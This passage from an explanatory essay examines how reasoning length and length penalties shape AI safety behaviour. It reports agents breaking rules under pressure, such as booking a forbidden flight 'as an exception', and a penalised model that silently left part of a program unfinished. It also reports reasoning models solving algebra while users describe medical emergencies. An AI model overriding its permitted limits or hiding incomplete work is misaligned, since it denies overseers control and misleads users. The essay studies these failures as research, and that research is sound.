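Some developers train models to consult safety rules while they reason, which makes the length of the reasoning trace more important. OpenAI described one such method, deliberative alignment, in December 2024. A model first answers requests with the relevant rules in its prompt and refers to them in its reasoning. The developer keeps the good examples, removes the rules from the prompts, and trains the model to produce the same reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the rules. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that comply with the rules, as judged by a grader that is given the rules.

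To use a rule in this way, a model has to recognise that a request might fall under it, recall what the rule permits, and work out how it applies to the details. This takes little work when the request is openly harmful, but much more when it is written in code or mixes a legitimate purpose with a harmful one. Reducing the room for reasoning should therefore have little effect on clear cases and a larger effect on unclear ones, much as in the drift-diffusion model.

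OpenAI's results are consistent with this. When it let its o1 model reason for longer, the model got better at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), while its scores on several easier safety tests stayed roughly flat.

A length penalty could also change what the model learns to recall. Suppose a model would refuse a certain request whether or not it went through the rule in its trace. Both traces earn the same reward for the answer, so a length penalty favours the one that leaves the rule out. Skipping the rule does no harm on that request, but the refactoring task showed that a preference for less demanding methods can spread from mathematics to unrelated work. A habit of skipping rules on easy requests might likewise spread to requests where the model needs them. Developers could reduce the risk by exempting reasoning about safety rules from the penalty,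 or by training on enough difficult requests that skipping the rules loses reward.

### Cooperation and honesty in models

More reasoning affects cooperation more clearly in models than in people. In 2025 Li and Shirado had language models play a game much like the one with the common project. Each model had 100 points and could keep them or contribute them all to a shared pool, which doubled them and split them evenly. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before it answers, contributed 96% of the time, while o1, which does, contributed 20% of the time.

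Those models differ in more than whether they reason, so comparing them can't show what caused the gap. Li and Shirado also prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step, and a handful of steps cut its cooperation nearly in half. This is better evidence that reasoning changed the decision, because the model stayed the same.

The result resembles Rand and colleagues' original finding and differs from the replication with 3,596 people. GPT-4o's dominant response is to cooperate, and reasoning leads it to the selfish choice that maximises its own points. Length pressure might therefore make a model more cooperative. But a reasoning model trained to write less is still a different model from GPT-4o, and if training has already made the selfish calculation its dominant response, it may just reach the same choice in fewer tokens.

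The evidence on honesty is more indirect. The penalised model that silently left out part of a program probably wasn't trying to deceive anyone, since stopping early and not admitting it both saved tokens. But a user who assumed the program was complete would still be misled. Disclosing a limitation takes extra words, as explaining a refusal does, so length pressure could make a model less forthcoming without making it more willing to state something false. An honesty test that checks only for false statements would not detect this.

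### When following the rules gets in the way

AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools, face other pressures besides length. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) studied what happens when an agent can't easily reach its goal without breaking a rule. In one scenario, a user urgently needs to be in Tokyo by 9 a.m., but the agent isn't allowed to book flights. It searches every rail route and finds that the fastest train would arrive five hours late. It then decides that the user's arrival matters more than the policy and books a flight "as an exception". Without the urgency, the agent apologises and explains that no permitted route is available.

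Jiang and Tang built such conflicts into three existing tests of agents and added a medical scenario. They measured rule-following as the average share of applicable rules the agent followed at each step. They counted an agent as successful if it reached the goal, even by breaking a rule, or gave a justified refusal when no permitted plan existed.

| Model | Rules followed, low pressure | Rules followed, high pressure | Success, low pressure | Success, high pressure |
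|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 60.9% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 12.2% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | 13.1% | 9.2% |

All five models followed fewer rules under high pressure. Jiang and Tang argue that capable agents strategically give up safety to reach their goals. GPT-4o's results fit this argument, since its success rate rose by 8 points while its rule-following fell by 17. Gemini also followed fewer rules, but its success rate fell.

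They also argue that better reasoning makes the problem worse, because the model uses it to justify the violation. When they asked GPT-4o to check its plan for violations before acting, its rule-following under pressure fell by 18.0 points instead of 16.6. But the same instruction slightly reduced the fall for Qwen3-32B, from 13.0 points to 12.2. These differences suggest that reflection provides little protection, but they are too small to show that it does harm.

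Keeping the pressure away from the part of the system that makes the plan reduced Gemini's fall in rule-following from 22.4 points to 12.5, but GPT-4o's only from 16.6 to 14.6.

A length penalty slightly reduces an agent's reward for checking the rules, whereas these scenarios reduce its reward for obeying them. Suppose checking a rule takes 300 tokens, the penalty is one point per 100,000 tokens, and completing the task earns one point. Skipping the check gains 0.003 points, while breaking a rule that blocks the task gains a whole point. The two problems also need different remedies. An agent that skipped a check to save tokens might follow the rule if it could reason for longer, but the agent that booked the flight had already considered the rule and overridden it.

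The two kinds of pressure can still combine. Jiang and Tang list strict time limits and step budgets among the sources of pressure, because an agent may not have enough steps left to complete the required checks. A tight token budget could have the same effect on a long task. Checking a rule would then use tokens that the agent needs to finish, so it would risk failing the whole task rather than just taking a small deduction. Anthropic warns that its smaller Haiku model may leave out checks at low effort in this kind of work.

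### Mathematics during an emergency

Sometimes the best response is to stop working on the task. *MortalMATH* (Lanzeray, Meilliez and colleagues, 2026) combines 10 algebra problems with 15 descriptions of the user's situation to make 150 scenarios. The situations range from a noisy airport to emergencies such as a failed parachute or a cobra bite that has left the user unable to feel their legs. Every description ends with the user still asking for help with the assignment.

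Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary language model, withheld the solution in nearly 80% of the most serious cases and told users to call emergency services. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, almost never did. When a user mentioned smelling burnt toast and having a numb face, which suggest a stroke, it began its response by setting up the polynomial. Even instructing it to put the user's safety above everything else had little effect.

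Long reasoning adds another danger here, because reasoning models often spent 10 to 15 seconds on the algebra before the user saw any answer. Some other models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, warned the user to get help but then also solved the problem. Lanzeray and colleagues counted these responses as failures to refuse, because they measured refusal by whether a response contained a final answer in the usual mathematical format. A low refusal rate therefore doesn't always mean that a model ignored the emergency.

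Lanzeray and colleagues suspect that training on problems with checkable answers teaches models never to stop before they have solved the problem, but they acknowledge that their only evidence is a correlation between model type and behaviour. GPT-4.1 nano also weakens the explanation, since it kept solving the problems even though it isn't a reasoning model.

A length penalty would probably shorten the delay but might not make the model mention the danger. If the model's dominant response to a mathematics problem is to solve it, less deliberation should produce the same solution sooner. A penalty that applies only to correct answers could strengthen this response, because during training every reward comes from solving the problem. The model would need to learn to check whether the user is in danger before it starts solving, and that check takes very few tokens.
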